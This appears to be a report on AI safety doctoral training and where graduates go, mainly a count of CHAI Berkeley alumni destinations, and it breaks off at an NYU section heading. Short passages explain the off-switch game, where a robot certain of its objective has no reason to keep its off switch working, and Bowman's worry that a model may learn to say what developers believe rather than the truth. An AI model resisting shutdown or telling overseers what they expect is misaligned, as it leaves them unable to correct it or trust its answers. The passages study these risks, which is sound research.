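# PhD Training in Academic AI Safety Groups and Where the Graduates Go

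## How AI doctorates work and where graduates usually go

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers did not intend. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the systems, but a few university groups also train doctoral students in it. Several foundations and companies have funded such students through dedicated fellowships. Graduates go on to companies, non-profit organisations, government bodies and universities. No official body counts them, so anyone studying where they go has to compile the numbers from public web pages and compare them with figures for computing graduates in general. If six in ten graduates of a safety group join companies, that is remarkable only if the share among all computing graduates is different.

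### Admission, money and time

A doctoral student in computing takes some courses, passes a qualifying exam, and then spends several years on research that leads to a thesis, which the student defends before a committee. One professor, called the supervisor (or "advisor" in the US), directs the research and often finds the money for it.

In the United States, students apply to a department, where a committee of professors reads the applications. The department formally makes the offer, but it often depends on whether a particular professor wants the student, since that professor may have to fund them. Some departments admit students first and let them find a supervisor during the first year. British applicants more often approach a named supervisor before applying. The main exception in Britain is the centre for doctoral training, a programme that admits students in yearly cohorts with shared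 teaching and central funding.

Few computing doctoral students in North America fund their own studies. The Computing Research Association's *CRA Taulbee Survey Definition Guide* (2025), written for departments that answer the association's yearly survey, groups funded students by the work expected of them. Teaching assistants generally spend at least 20 hours a week on undergraduate courses. Research assistants spend at least 20 hours a week on a laboratory's research, typically funded by an outside grant to the supervisor or laboratory. Full-support fellows hold a fellowship from inside or outside the university and generally pursue their own research under a supervisor.

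Fellows are a small minority of supported students. The Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support* lists about 9,600 research assistants, 7,700 teaching assistants and 1,200 full-support fellows at 108 departments and schools in 2025. Outside money paid for about 60% of the research assistants and 1% of the teaching assistants. About 410 of the fellows, or roughly 2% of all supported students, had outside money.

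The students in that 2% have unusual freedom. A grant pays for a stated project, and the professor who won it has to show results on that project, so a research assistant who would rather study something else does so in whatever time is left. A student who arrives with a fellowship costs the supervisor much less and isn't tied to a grant's project. The supervisor can then agree to a topic that no current grant covers, or take a student they couldn't otherwise afford. This matters most in a young subject with few grants of its own, as AI safety was when the first dedicated fellowships began. But a fellow still needs a supervisor who can judge the work, and a two-year fellowship leaves most of an American doctorate to be funded another way.

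Fellowships also pay somewhat better. At US computer science departments in 2025–26, the median nine-month stipend was $34,000 for a fellow, against about $27,400 for a research assistant and $26,500 for a teaching assistant. Pay differs more between private and public universities than between types of support. The median research assistant received $39,050 at a private department and $26,000 at a public one. The National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, a large federal program, pays $37,000 plus an education allowance, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies.

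A doctorate usually takes longer in the United States than in Britain. According to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, a table from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, people who earned computing doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 7.0 years from the start of graduate school. Their median age was 30.8. A British doctorate usually takes three to four years of full-time study. British students specialise earlier, commonly arrive with a master's degree, and do less compulsory coursework. Their funding normally runs for a fixed term of about the same length as the doctorate.

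An American who finished in 2025 typically started around 2019 and chose a field well before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, describes the same lag, noting that a large increase in the 2024 intake would show up among graduates only around 2029 or 2030. Current graduate counts therefore reflect the choices of students who entered a much smaller field.

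### Where computing graduates go

The usual source for base rates (the share of all computing or AI doctorates that reach a given kind of employer) is the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, a yearly survey of North American departments that award computing doctorates. According to its chapter *Doctoral Programs*, 61.7% of graduates of US doctoral programs with known outcomes went to industry, 32.2% to academia and 2.9% to government. A further 2.4% were self-employed or doing something else, and 0.7% were unemployed.

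The phrase "with known outcomes" carries a lot of weight here. Departments reported 2,093 graduates and did not know what had become of 578 of them, more than a quarter. The 61.7% is 935 industry jobs divided by the 1,515 graduates whose outcome the departments did know. To see how far the missing graduates could move it, write N for all graduates, k for those known to be in industry and u for the unknown. If none of the unknown went to industry, the true share is k/N. If all of them did, it is (k + u)/N:

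- lowest possible share: 935 / 2,093 = 44.7%
- highest possible share: (935 + 578) / 2,093 = 72.3%

It is unlikely that all or none of the missing graduates went to industry. If half of them did, the industry share is 58.5%, and if four in five did, it is 66.8%. The published 61.7% is right only if the missing graduates went to industry at the same rate as the rest. Departments may lose touch more easily with graduates who join start-ups than with those who become professors, which would make the published figure too low, but this is only a guess. The range of possible shares is u/N wide for every destination, here 27.6 percentage points, so estimates for rare destinations are very imprecise. The government share, for example, could be anywhere from 2.1% to 29.7%.

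These bounds also cover only the departments that answered. The Computing Research Association invited 226 departments and schools, and 141 (62%) provided data.

A federal survey gives a partial check, because it questions the graduates themselves and, as the National Academies note, has consistently had response rates above 90%. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Employment sector of research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments* puts 65.4% of the computing doctorates of 2024 in industry, 27.6% in academia, 3.1% in non-profit organisations and 2.5% in government. These figures cover only the 1,372 of that year's 2,595 computing doctorates who had a definite job in the United States when they answered, excluding postdocs, the fixed-term research posts that many graduates take before a permanent one. Leaving out postdocs raises industry's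 share, since most of them are at universities, and the agency also counts the self-employed as industry, which the Computing Research Association does not. Given those differences, the two surveys agree quite well. For an ordinary group of computing graduates, a fair expectation is above 60% in industry and below 5% in government.

Pay explains some of the split. The National Academies report that 2023 median salaries for computing research positions were $170,000 in industry, $130,000 in government and $110,000 in academia (for nine months). Citizenship also limits who can go into government, because many federal jobs are open only to US citizens and 57.7% of American computing doctorates in 2024 went to people on temporary visas.

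The industry share also varies from year to year. Because the departments that report can differ each year, the Computing Research Association tracks changes using a fixed cohort of 63 departments and schools that reported their doctoral numbers every year from 2020 to 2025. Among their US graduates with known outcomes, industry's share was 63.1% in 2022, 60.0% in 2023, 54.8% in 2024 and 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share moved the other way, reaching 40.1% in 2024 and falling to 33.1% in 2025.

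The 2024 dip looks real. In the federal survey, which covers the same academic year, industry's share of computing doctorates fell by about the same amount, from 71.3% in 2023 to 65.4% in 2024. A weak job market is one plausible reason, since the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics found that the proportion of new doctorates with definite employment fell in every broad field of science and engineering that year. A group whose students finished in 2024 could therefore look unusually academic for reasons unrelated to its subject, and a dozen graduates would be too few to tell whether the year or the subject was responsible.

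### AI doctorates on their own

Safety students are mostly AI students, so AI doctorates are the closer comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, takes its figures on AI doctorates in the United States and Canada from the same Taulbee data. Its education chapter seems inconsistent about the share of graduates going to industry. One highlight states that the number of new AI doctorates rose 22% from 2022 to 2024 while "the share going to industry has stayed flat". In the body of the chapter, however, industry's share falls from a peak of 77% in 2022 to 65%, and a chart gives the 2024 figure as 62.75%.

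The chapter's yearly counts show that the number of new AI doctorates hired by industry stayed nearly flat, at 280 in 2022, 278 in 2023 and 288 in 2024. The headline mislabels this number as a share. Over the same period, the total across industry, academia and government rose from 362 to 442, so industry's share fell from 77.3% to 65.2%. The 62.75% figure uses a larger denominator that also includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other position, so comparing it with 77% overstates the fall by a couple of points.

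The highlight also attributes all of the growth to academia, which is nearly right. Academia gained 66 of the 80 additional graduates, rising from 79 to 145, while industry gained 8 and government 6. Stanford HAI takes the shift as evidence against the common claim of a "brain drain" from universities. That reading is reasonable for 2022 to 2024, but the series ends in the year when industry's share of all computing doctorates was lowest, and in the fixed cohort that share had recovered most of its loss by 2025. These figures don't show whether industry's share of AI doctorates recovered too.

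| Destination | All computing, 2025 | All computing, 2024 | AI only, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 61.7% | 65.4% | 62.75% |
| Academia | 32.2% | 27.6% | 31.59% |
| Government | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.96% |
| Non-profit | no separate class | 3.1% | no separate class |
| Other, including unemployed | 3.2% | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Coverage | US, known outcomes | US jobs, no postdocs | US and Canada |
| Source | Computing Research Association | National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics | Stanford HAI |

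All of these figures are North American, but two of the university groups best known for safety work are in London and Oxford. Vitae (2025), a British organisation concerned with researchers' careers, reviewed Britain's surveys of graduate careers and proposed a new model. It found, among other weaknesses, that data on academic staff alone miss the growing number of researchers who work elsewhere. The American base rates are not a very good substitute for data on British safety graduates, because the British degree is shorter and the job market is different.

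### Record degrees, fewer new students

The number of graduates is at a record high, but fewer students are starting doctorates. In the fixed cohort, computer science doctorates rose from 897 in 2020 to 1,164 in 2024 and 1,351 in 2025. New computer science doctoral students in the cohort peaked at 1,714 in 2021 and numbered 1,446 in 2025, down 15% from 2024. The Computing Research Association found a similar drop in a wider sample of 119 departments and schools covering all computing fields, where the number of new doctoral students fell 12.8%, from 3,419 in 2024 to 2,982 in 2025.

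This reflects a shortage of places rather than applicants. Between 2022 and 2025, international applications to the cohort's doctoral programmes rose from 15,469 to 29,071, and domestic applications rose from 4,444 to 6,419. The National Academies had already concluded that computing programmes would admit more students if they had the money and professors to train them.

Federal cuts to research grants and tighter visa rules, both introduced in 2025, are obvious possible causes. Grant cuts could reduce admissions because outside grants fund most research assistants, and a professor who doubts the next grant will come has good reason not to promise a student six years of support. Visa rules could keep admitted students from enrolling. Rising applications are not evidence against a visa effect, because most American departments close applications in December, and most applicants for autumn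 2025 had applied before the rules changed.

The 2025 intake offers slight evidence against visa trouble as the main cause of the fall. About 70% of new computer science doctoral students whose residency the departments knew came from abroad, compared with about 66% of all enrolled computer science doctoral students. If visa trouble had caused most of the fall, the share from abroad would probably be lower among new students than among those already enrolled, though comparing the 2025 intake with that of 2024 would be a better test. Visa policy may take longer to have an effect, and Stanford HAI expects it to reduce the number of foreign graduates over the coming years.

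The fall may also have more ordinary causes. Total computer science enrolment in the cohort reached a record 10,056 in 2025, so students from the large intakes of the early 2020s still fill many of the places that supervisors can offer. There are also fewer supervisors. The Computing Research Association found that its fixed cohort lost tenure-track professors at every rank, including 6.6% of assistant professors. The association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of a steep fall in total master's enrolment, but it names no cause for the doctoral fall. It is not yet clear how much of the 15% fall was due to the grant cuts or visa problems, and how much would have happened anyway.

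Whatever the cause, the association expects fewer doctorates in the early 2030s. With places scarce, outside funding is more valuable than before to a student who wants to work on AI safety, because it can pay for a place the supervisor could not otherwise offer.

### Rules for counting destinations

Comparing safety graduates with these base rates requires fixed classes. Universities and statistical agencies already sort doctoral graduates by type of employer. UCSF's *Career Outcomes Taxonomy Definitions*, from the University of California, San Francisco, has academia, government, for-profit, non-profit and other. The counts of safety graduates that follow use five destinations, which split the corporate class in two and narrow the non-profit one:

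- frontier lab: a company that trains the most capable general AI models, here OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI
- other company: any other business, including one that the graduate founded
- safety non-profit: a non-profit organisation outside a university whose main work is AI safety research, evaluation, training or advocacy
- government: a public body, such as the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced AI models
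- university: a professorship, a postdoc or any other university post

The first two together correspond to "industry" in the surveys. The surveys give no base rate for frontier labs, the destination that people in AI safety argue about most, because neither separates them from the rest of industry. The base rate for safety non-profits is only rough, because the federal figure of 3.1% includes non-profits of every kind.

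Each graduate can have entries for a first post and a latest post. The first post is the first job after the doctorate, including a university postdoc. The latest post is the most recent job listed on a dated public page. Someone who finishes in 2021, spends two years as a university postdoc and then joins Anthropic counts under "university" for the first post and "frontier lab" for the latest. Mixing the two would be misleading because both surveys record where people go straight after graduating, so only first posts are fairly comparable with them. Latest posts are a better guide to where people in the field work now, but they overrepresent employers that have been hiring recently, and they become outdated faster for some people than for others.

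Shares are percentages of known outcomes, as in the Taulbee Survey, and the number of missing graduates is listed alongside. In a group of twelve with three people missing, the true share for any destination can lie within a range 25 points wide, which makes it about as uncertain as the national figure. One person changing jobs in a group that small also moves the result by eight points.

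## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the older university groups working on AI safety, and it publishes enough about its students for outsiders to count them. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, launched it in August 2016. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, awarded it $5.6 million that month, according to Timelines' independently compiled *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counted roughly 25 doctoral students, nine faculty investigators and 18 affiliated professors.

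Russell's complaint about ordinary AI research is that it gives a machine a fixed objective and assumes the objective is correct. He often cites social media feeds that maximise "engagement". CHAI studies machines that try to help people get what they want, stay unsure what that is, and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. The off-switch game, which the doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out with his supervisors, shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a robot is considering an action worth U to its user, where U may be positive or negative. It has three options:

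- act at once, worth E[U]
- switch itself off, worth 0
- wait for the user, who blocks the action whenever U is negative, worth E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6. A robot that is certain U is positive gains nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to keep its off switch working. The argument assumes that users know their own interests. If they often block good actions by mistake, waiting is less valuable.

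Few CHAI theses are like this. Students have also worked on robot collision avoidance, recommender systems, human cognition and the ethics of machine learning, so it isn't always obvious which of them trained in AI safety.

### Getting in

CHAI does not admit students. Its *Work With Us* page tells undergraduates to apply directly to the appropriate Berkeley graduate programme. Applicants may mention CHAI, but its staff won't review applications or give feedback on them, and will discuss supervision only after the university has made an offer. Individual professors can give more guidance. Emma Pierson, one of CHAI's newer faculty members, asked applicants for autumn 2025 to name her in their applications.

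A student who wants to study AI safety at Berkeley must compete with all other applicants for a place in one of the most selective computing departments in the world. Anyone admitted would have had good job prospects even with a thesis on another subject, such as databases. A high share of CHAI graduates at frontier labs could therefore reflect Berkeley's selectivity more than CHAI's training, so it is worth comparing them with other Berkeley graduates.

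An internship is another way to get to know the group. According to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, an AI-generated summary on a jobs board, interns work with a mentor for 12 to 16 weeks, and most projects lead to a first-author workshop paper. Research experience helps but isn't required. The pay is $5,000 a month in person or $3,500 remotely, while the median research assistant at a public computer science department gets about $2,900 a month. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 over two years, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups, to cover the interns' stipends, software and computing.

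At least four of CHAI's current doctoral students were interns first: Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Julian Yocum and Michelle Li. They are among only ten students CHAI lists as starting their doctorates in 2022 or later. The internship offers no formal advantage in admissions, but a paper and a reference from a Berkeley researcher presumably help. Most interns go elsewhere. CHAI lists more than 50 former interns, several of whom began doctorates at Oxford, Stanford and other universities.

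Doctoral students also train by mentoring interns. CHAI's *Internship Mentor Profiles* lets applicants name the mentors they would most like, and at least 15 doctoral students have taken on interns. Adam Gleave mentored at least eight before he founded his own research organisation. Few doctoral students in computing get that much practice at running other people's projects.

### Supervision and money

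CHAI's *Our People* lists ten faculty members. Five are Berkeley computer scientists who can take doctoral students: Russell, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan, Pierson and Serina Chang. The others are psychologists or work at Cornell, Michigan or Princeton. Pierson and Chang mostly study health, inequality and social behaviour, so a student who wants to work on controlling advanced AI has fewer choices than the list suggests.

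As of September 2026, CHAI listed 20 doctoral students and named a supervisor for 12 of them. Russell supervised 11 of those 12, five of them jointly. Of his five co-supervisors, only Dragan belongs to CHAI's faculty. Nika Haghtalab is an affiliate, and Claire Tomlin, Jiantao Jiao and Sanjit Seshia appear in neither group.

Joint supervision brings in skills that CHAI lacks. Anand Siththaranjan, whom Russell supervises with Tomlin, draws on control theory, and Niklas Lauffer, whom Russell supervised with Seshia, used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification. A second supervisor can also write references, find money and take over if the first becomes unavailable. Students without one need this backup more, since so much of the group depends on Russell.

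Donors provide most of CHAI's money. The largest grant on record is $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year for the whole centre. Open Philanthropy recommended it in 2021, partly to expand student training, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of $200,000 over two years, which CHAI planned to spend on research by graduate students and postdocs. Grants like these give supervisors some of the freedom that fellowships give students. Some students have also brought their own fellowships. Karim Abdel Sadek, for example, holds one from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

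The group has not kept growing despite the money. Among the 20 students listed in September 2026, five had started in 2020, three in 2021, four in 2022, two in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025. The 2025 figure could be too low, because CHAI may be slow to add new students to its website. But if the five-year grant ran from 2021, it is now ending, and Berkeley faces the same shortage of places as other American departments.

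### Changing subject midway

Rohin Shah started his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, which tries to get computers to write programs from a description of what they should do. He joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. He then worked on systems that can assist people without knowing at first what they want, and finished in 2020. As a student, he also started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of safety research that grew out of emails he had been sending inside CHAI.

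The American system allows this kind of change. Shah's place was with the department, so he could join another group without applying again. He still had more than two years left, at a stage when a British student would normally have been finishing.

Shah was not the only one already at Berkeley. Five of the 15 former doctoral students on CHAI's alumni list began their doctorates before the centre existed. Hadfield-Menell started in 2013 and turned towards AI safety while he was there. A new safety group at an American university can therefore produce graduates sooner than the usual six years if it can attract students from the rest of the department. Admission figures would also leave out some of the people a group trains.

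### The 15 on the alumni list

By latest post, the 15 former doctoral students on the list divide as follows:

- **Frontier labs, 5:** Shah and Michael Dennis at Google DeepMind, Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer at OpenAI, and Smitha Milli at Meta
- **Safety non-profits, 5:** Gleave and Vael Gates at FAR AI, Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety, Daniel Filan at MATS and Lawrence Chan at METR
- **Universities, 3:** Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton
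- **Other companies, 2:** Thanard Kurutach at Cruise and Thomas Krendl Gilbert at Hortus AI
- **Government, 0**

Some of these entries are old. CHAI seems to update the job title at the top of each entry more often than the biography underneath. Gilbert's title is chief executive of Hortus AI, for example, but in his biography he is still about to start a postdoc at Cornell Tech. This helps the count because one entry can contain both the first post and a later one, but the job titles are undated. Kurutach's entry is probably wrong by now, because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. If he has since joined a frontier lab, those labs employ six of the 15.

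Two of the 15 may not have finished the degree. Chan's biography still describes him as pursuing it, and Filan's gives no finishing date. Excluding them lowers the safety non-profits' share from 33% (five of 15) to 23% (three of 13) and raises the frontier labs' share from 33% to 38%.

Russell's yearly reports are a useful check because they are dated, but they can contain errors. Russell wrote that six CHAI students completed doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021 and listed six destinations, including Oregon State University. But Karthika Mohan, who went to Oregon State, had been a postdoc at the centre, according to CHAI's announcement of her move (CHAI, 2021), so the correct number of students was five.

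### Five graduates missing from the list

At least five other people finished doctorates at CHAI. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) names Paria Rashidinejad, who became a postdoc at Berkeley, and Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Scott Emmons earned his doctorate under Russell and now works at Google DeepMind, though CHAI lists him as an affiliate. Lauffer and Hanlin Zhu were still listed as current students in September 2026, but the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab, which includes CHAI, had already featured them in its showcase of that year's graduates (BAIR, 2026). Lauffer was going to Google DeepMind and Zhu to OpenAI.

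The table lists all 20 people. An asterisk marks the seven whose current employer is assumed to have been their first.

| Former student | Doctorate | First post | Latest post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Stanford* | Stanford |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | MIT | MIT |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Waymo | Princeton |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
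| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Cornell Tech, postdoc | Hortus AI |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2021 | Cruise | Cruise |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Stanford, postdoc | FAR AI |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | University postdoc | Meta |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | FAR AI | FAR AI |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Center for AI Safety* | Center for AI Safety |
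| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | OpenAI* | OpenAI |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | OpenAI* | OpenAI |
| Lawrence Chan | until 2023 | METR* | METR |
| Daniel Filan | no dates | MATS* | MATS |
| Paria Rashidinejad | until 2022 or 2023 | Berkeley, postdoc | Berkeley, postdoc |
| Andrea Bajcsy | until 2022 or 2023 | Carnegie Mellon | Carnegie Mellon |
| Scott Emmons | no dates | Google DeepMind* | Google DeepMind |
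| Niklas Lauffer | 2021–2026 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Hanlin Zhu | 2021–2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI |

With the five added, eight of the 20 graduates (40%) were at frontier labs in their latest post, five each (25%) were at safety non-profits and universities, and two (10%) were at other companies. On the alumni list alone, labs and non-profits had equal numbers. The list understates the labs' share because CHAI is slow to move recent graduates onto it, and recent graduates have gone to labs.

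Fourteen of the 20 left by 2023, and two of them, Shah and Dennis, went straight to a frontier lab. All four people known to have finished in 2024 or later are at frontier labs, three at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. Four is a very small sample, and the first posts of Toyer and Watkins are assumed. Still, the description of CHAI as sending its graduates equally to labs, non-profits and universities fits only its first seven years.

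The missing data could weaken or strengthen this pattern. Seven of the students CHAI still listed as current in September 2026 had started in 2019 or 2020, and a typical American computing doctorate takes 5.7 years, so some have probably left. If all seven had finished, the labs' share of 27 people would be between 30%, if none of the seven joined a lab, and 56%, if all did.

The graduates' first jobs look more academic than their latest ones. Seven of the 20 went first to a university, four of them as postdocs. Three of those four have since left academia: Milli for Meta, Gates for FAR AI and Gilbert for his company. Only Fisac moved the other way, from the self-driving car company Waymo to Princeton. In CHAI's part of the field, a postdoc seems to have led out of academia more often than to a professorship, though some people, such as Hadfield-Menell and Bajcsy, went straight to professorships.

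All three professors on CHAI's alumni list began their doctorates in 2012 or 2013. Bajcsy is the only later addition. Professors take longer to appear in such a count because many spend years as postdocs first, but most later graduates now have jobs that rarely lead back to a university.

The absence of graduates in government could easily be chance, since at the national rate of 2.9% we would expect fewer than one of the 20 to go there. Four of the 20 took first jobs at safety non-profits, which is much harder to attribute to chance, because we would also expect fewer than one at the federal rate of 3.1% for all non-profits.

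### Non-profits that former students founded

Two of those four founded the organisations they went to. Gleave founded FAR AI, which Russell called a "research company" although it is a non-profit, and Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which combines research with public advocacy. Gates later joined FAR AI as head of community. So three of the five former students now at safety non-profits work at organisations that CHAI students started.

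The remaining two are at METR, which tests what AI models can do, and MATS, which runs short mentored research placements. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was in CHAI's first group of interns in 2017.

These graduates created the jobs they filled, so the non-profit share does not measure how many safety non-profits were recruiting. There were few to apply to in 2022. The share also depends heavily on two people. If Gleave and Hendrycks had joined Google DeepMind and Gates had stayed at Stanford, two of the 20 graduates would be at non-profits and ten at labs.

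Gleave continued his doctoral research at FAR AI. As a student he showed that an AI player trained by reinforcement learning can lose to an opponent whose moves look almost random, because the opponent's behaviour confuses it. He and others, including Dennis and Russell, later applied the idea to Go. Their program beat superhuman Go systems with a strategy that, according to Russell, no human would fall for. The paper appeared in 2023, the year Gleave finished his PhD. FAR AI offered a way to continue such work with full-time staff, without waiting for a faculty job or persuading a company to take it up.

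### Which theses count

Some of the 20 arguably did not train in AI safety. Kurutach wrote his thesis on planning with learned models. Zhu studied how language models reason, Rashidinejad studied how systems can learn from existing data, and Gates studied how people infer each other's beliefs and intentions. Sadigh's doctorate was almost over when CHAI opened. Excluding these five leaves 15.

A stricter count would include only people who worked directly on making AI systems safe or aligning them with human wishes. It would exclude Dennis (methods for generating training environments), Watkins (human supervision), Milli (recommender systems), Fisac and Bajcsy (robotics) and Gilbert (machine ethics). The remaining nine are Shah, Toyer, Emmons, Lauffer, Gleave, Hendrycks, Filan, Chan and Hadfield-Menell.

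| Latest post | All 20 | Without the five doubtful theses (15) | Direct safety research only (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 8 (40%) | 7 (47%) | 4 (44%) |
| Other company | 2 (10%) | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| Safety non-profit | 5 (25%) | 4 (27%) | 4 (44%) |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| University | 5 (25%) | 3 (20%) | 1 (11%) |

The share of graduates at frontier labs barely changes with the definition, but the share at universities falls from a quarter to a ninth under the strict one, because most of the CHAI graduates who became professors came from its robotics side. The strict definition is probably too narrow. It excludes Watkins for having worked on learning from human supervision, which seems odd because that work is close to the centre of how companies now align their models. Other people would sort the borderline cases differently.

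A comparison with national figures should include all 20 graduates, because computing departments report every graduate regardless of thesis topic. The narrower counts are better for tracking where people with safety expertise end up. Neither the full count nor the narrower ones show what work graduates do after the degree. Gates studied social cognition and now works at a safety non-profit. Toyer's job on OpenAI's model safety team is plainly safety work, but Zhu's job at the same company may have nothing to do with safety.

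### Compared with other Berkeley graduates

BAIR's 2026 showcase lists 37 graduating doctoral students with their supervisors, research and plans, and gives destinations for 23 of them. Four were joining frontier labs: Lauffer, Zhu, Lisa Dunlap (Anthropic) and Xiuyu Li (xAI). Twelve were going to other named companies or their own start-ups, and two more to industry without naming an employer. Five were going to universities, counting Haozhi Qi, who had both a research job at Amazon and a faculty post at Chicago. The 18 going to industry make up 78% of those with a known destination, well above the 61.7% for American computing doctorates in 2025.

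The other 14 had no job to report, and most were still looking for one. The showcase also advertises people to employers, so those without jobs have a particular reason to be in it.

Russell supervised two of the 37 graduates, and both went to frontier labs. Of the other 21 whose destinations are known, two went to frontier labs. The table compares the first posts of these 21 with those of CHAI's 20 graduates.

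| First post | CHAI, 2017–2026 (20) | Rest of the 2026 showcase (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 7 (35%) | 2 (10%) |
| Other company | 2 (10%) | 14 (67%) |
| Safety non-profit | 4 (20%) | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 0 |
| University | 7 (35%) | 5 (24%) |

Even if the two graduates with unnamed employers were going to frontier labs, the labs' share outside CHAI would only be 19%. Berkeley's name and selective admissions can't fully explain CHAI's figure, since the other graduates had both. The two groups work on different subjects. Many of the others work on robotics, computer vision or medicine, and went to companies that specialise in those fields, such as Physical Intelligence, Waymo and Luma AI. A CHAI student who works on language models or reward learning has skills that frontier labs want, and a student elsewhere at Berkeley with the same skills might do equally well. Dunlap, for example,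 had no connection with CHAI, but she studied how to audit generative models and went to Anthropic.

The comparison also covers ten years of CHAI graduates but only one year of graduates from the rest of the lab. It makes CHAI look more academic than the rest of the lab, but all seven first jobs that CHAI graduates took at universities date from 2023 or earlier. A fairer test would compare the two groups year by year. That would take more than a single year in which CHAI had two graduates, and the BAIR blog's ten latest posts in June 2026 did not include a 2025 showcase.

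The difference in how many went to non-profits is the least likely to disappear with better data. None of the 21 was joining a non-profit outside a university, whether it worked on safety or not. Frontier labs recruited from several Berkeley groups in 2026, while the safety non-profits in this count have relied on people who already knew the field.

### Students of former students

Professors can pass on a research tradition in a way that people at companies usually can't, so the university posts on CHAI's list may matter more than one would expect from only three. Hadfield-Menell became an assistant professor at MIT in July 2021. Doctoral students there apply to the department, as they do at Berkeley. A student who joined him in his first autumn and took the national median of 5.7 years would finish in 2027, so it is too early to learn much from counting his group's graduates.

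Hadfield-Menell supervised Yocum at MIT, where Yocum studied physics and AI. Yocum also interned at CHAI, on a project about negotiation between AI agents that Hadfield-Menell supervised with the CHAI researcher Justin Svegliato, and started a doctorate at Berkeley in 2024. Hadfield-Menell has also kept publishing with his former supervisors. In 2022 he wrote a paper with Dragan, Russell and the CHAI student Micah Carroll on recommender systems that change what their users want.

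Sadigh has had longer to train people, though she has the weakest claim of anyone on CHAI's list to have trained there. Erdem Bıyık finished his doctorate under her at Stanford in 2022, studying how robots can learn from different kinds of human feedback. He then did a postdoc at Berkeley with Russell and Dragan and became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California in 2023.

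## New York University and Cambridge: when a supervisor leaves

CHAI depends heavily on Russell, who has stayed at Berkeley. Two other groups lost the professor they depended on. Sam Bowman, who studies language models at New York University (NYU), went on leave in 2022 and now leads a research group at Anthropic. David Krueger, who ran a safety group at Cambridge, moved to the University of Montreal in 2024. Students rely on a supervisor for direction, references and often money, so a departure could cut their doctorates short or lead them to follow the professor. Neither seems to have happened at NYU, where the record is fuller. Prospective students who had not yet applied probably lost the most.

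### A group founded during its head's leave

Bowman was already on sabbatical at Anthropic when he published the post introducing the NYU Alignment Research Group. His leave had begun in summer 2022. The group started with about a dozen researchers, including doctoral students and research scientists. A second professor collaborated with them, and someone from outside the group advised them. Open Philanthropy provided some of the money. Bowman described university labs as mostly labels for clusters of people in existing departments, and the new name was meant to signal that these people would choose their research with long-term risks in mind.

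The group planned experiments on how people can supervise a model that has more knowledge than they do. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, people solve a task with help from an unreliable model that has knowledge they lack. If they do better with the model than either they or the model would alone, their way of questioning it has some promise.

Bowman worried about what models learn from ordinary training. Rewarding a model for truthful answers may teach it to try to tell the truth, but a model that understands its situation well enough may instead learn to say whatever its developers believe. The two kinds of model behave the same unless the developers are wrong about something.

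### What Bowman looked for

Doctoral applicants had to apply through a department. The NYU Machine Learning for Language group, a wider team that also includes Bowman, directs them to data science, computer science or linguistics and warns that they can apply to only one of the three in a given year.

Bowman had more freedom in hiring staff. He told candidates for the first jobs that he would be a less hands-on mentor than usual because of his position at Anthropic, so he wanted people who could work fairly independently. He also wanted some record of work on alignment, but for a job open to people without a doctorate, a few thoughtful forum posts could be enough. In a later online comment, he wrote that he would nearly always prefer someone in the top tenth on two or three research skills to someone with a world-class olympiad result and weaker skills.

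He did not insist on agreement about AI risk, and noted in the introductory post that not everyone in the group would endorse all of his arguments. In an earlier profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, he offered to co-supervise students interested in those risks who wanted to use a wider range of methods. His own students mostly built benchmarks, collected data and studied human feedback.

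### Running the group from a distance

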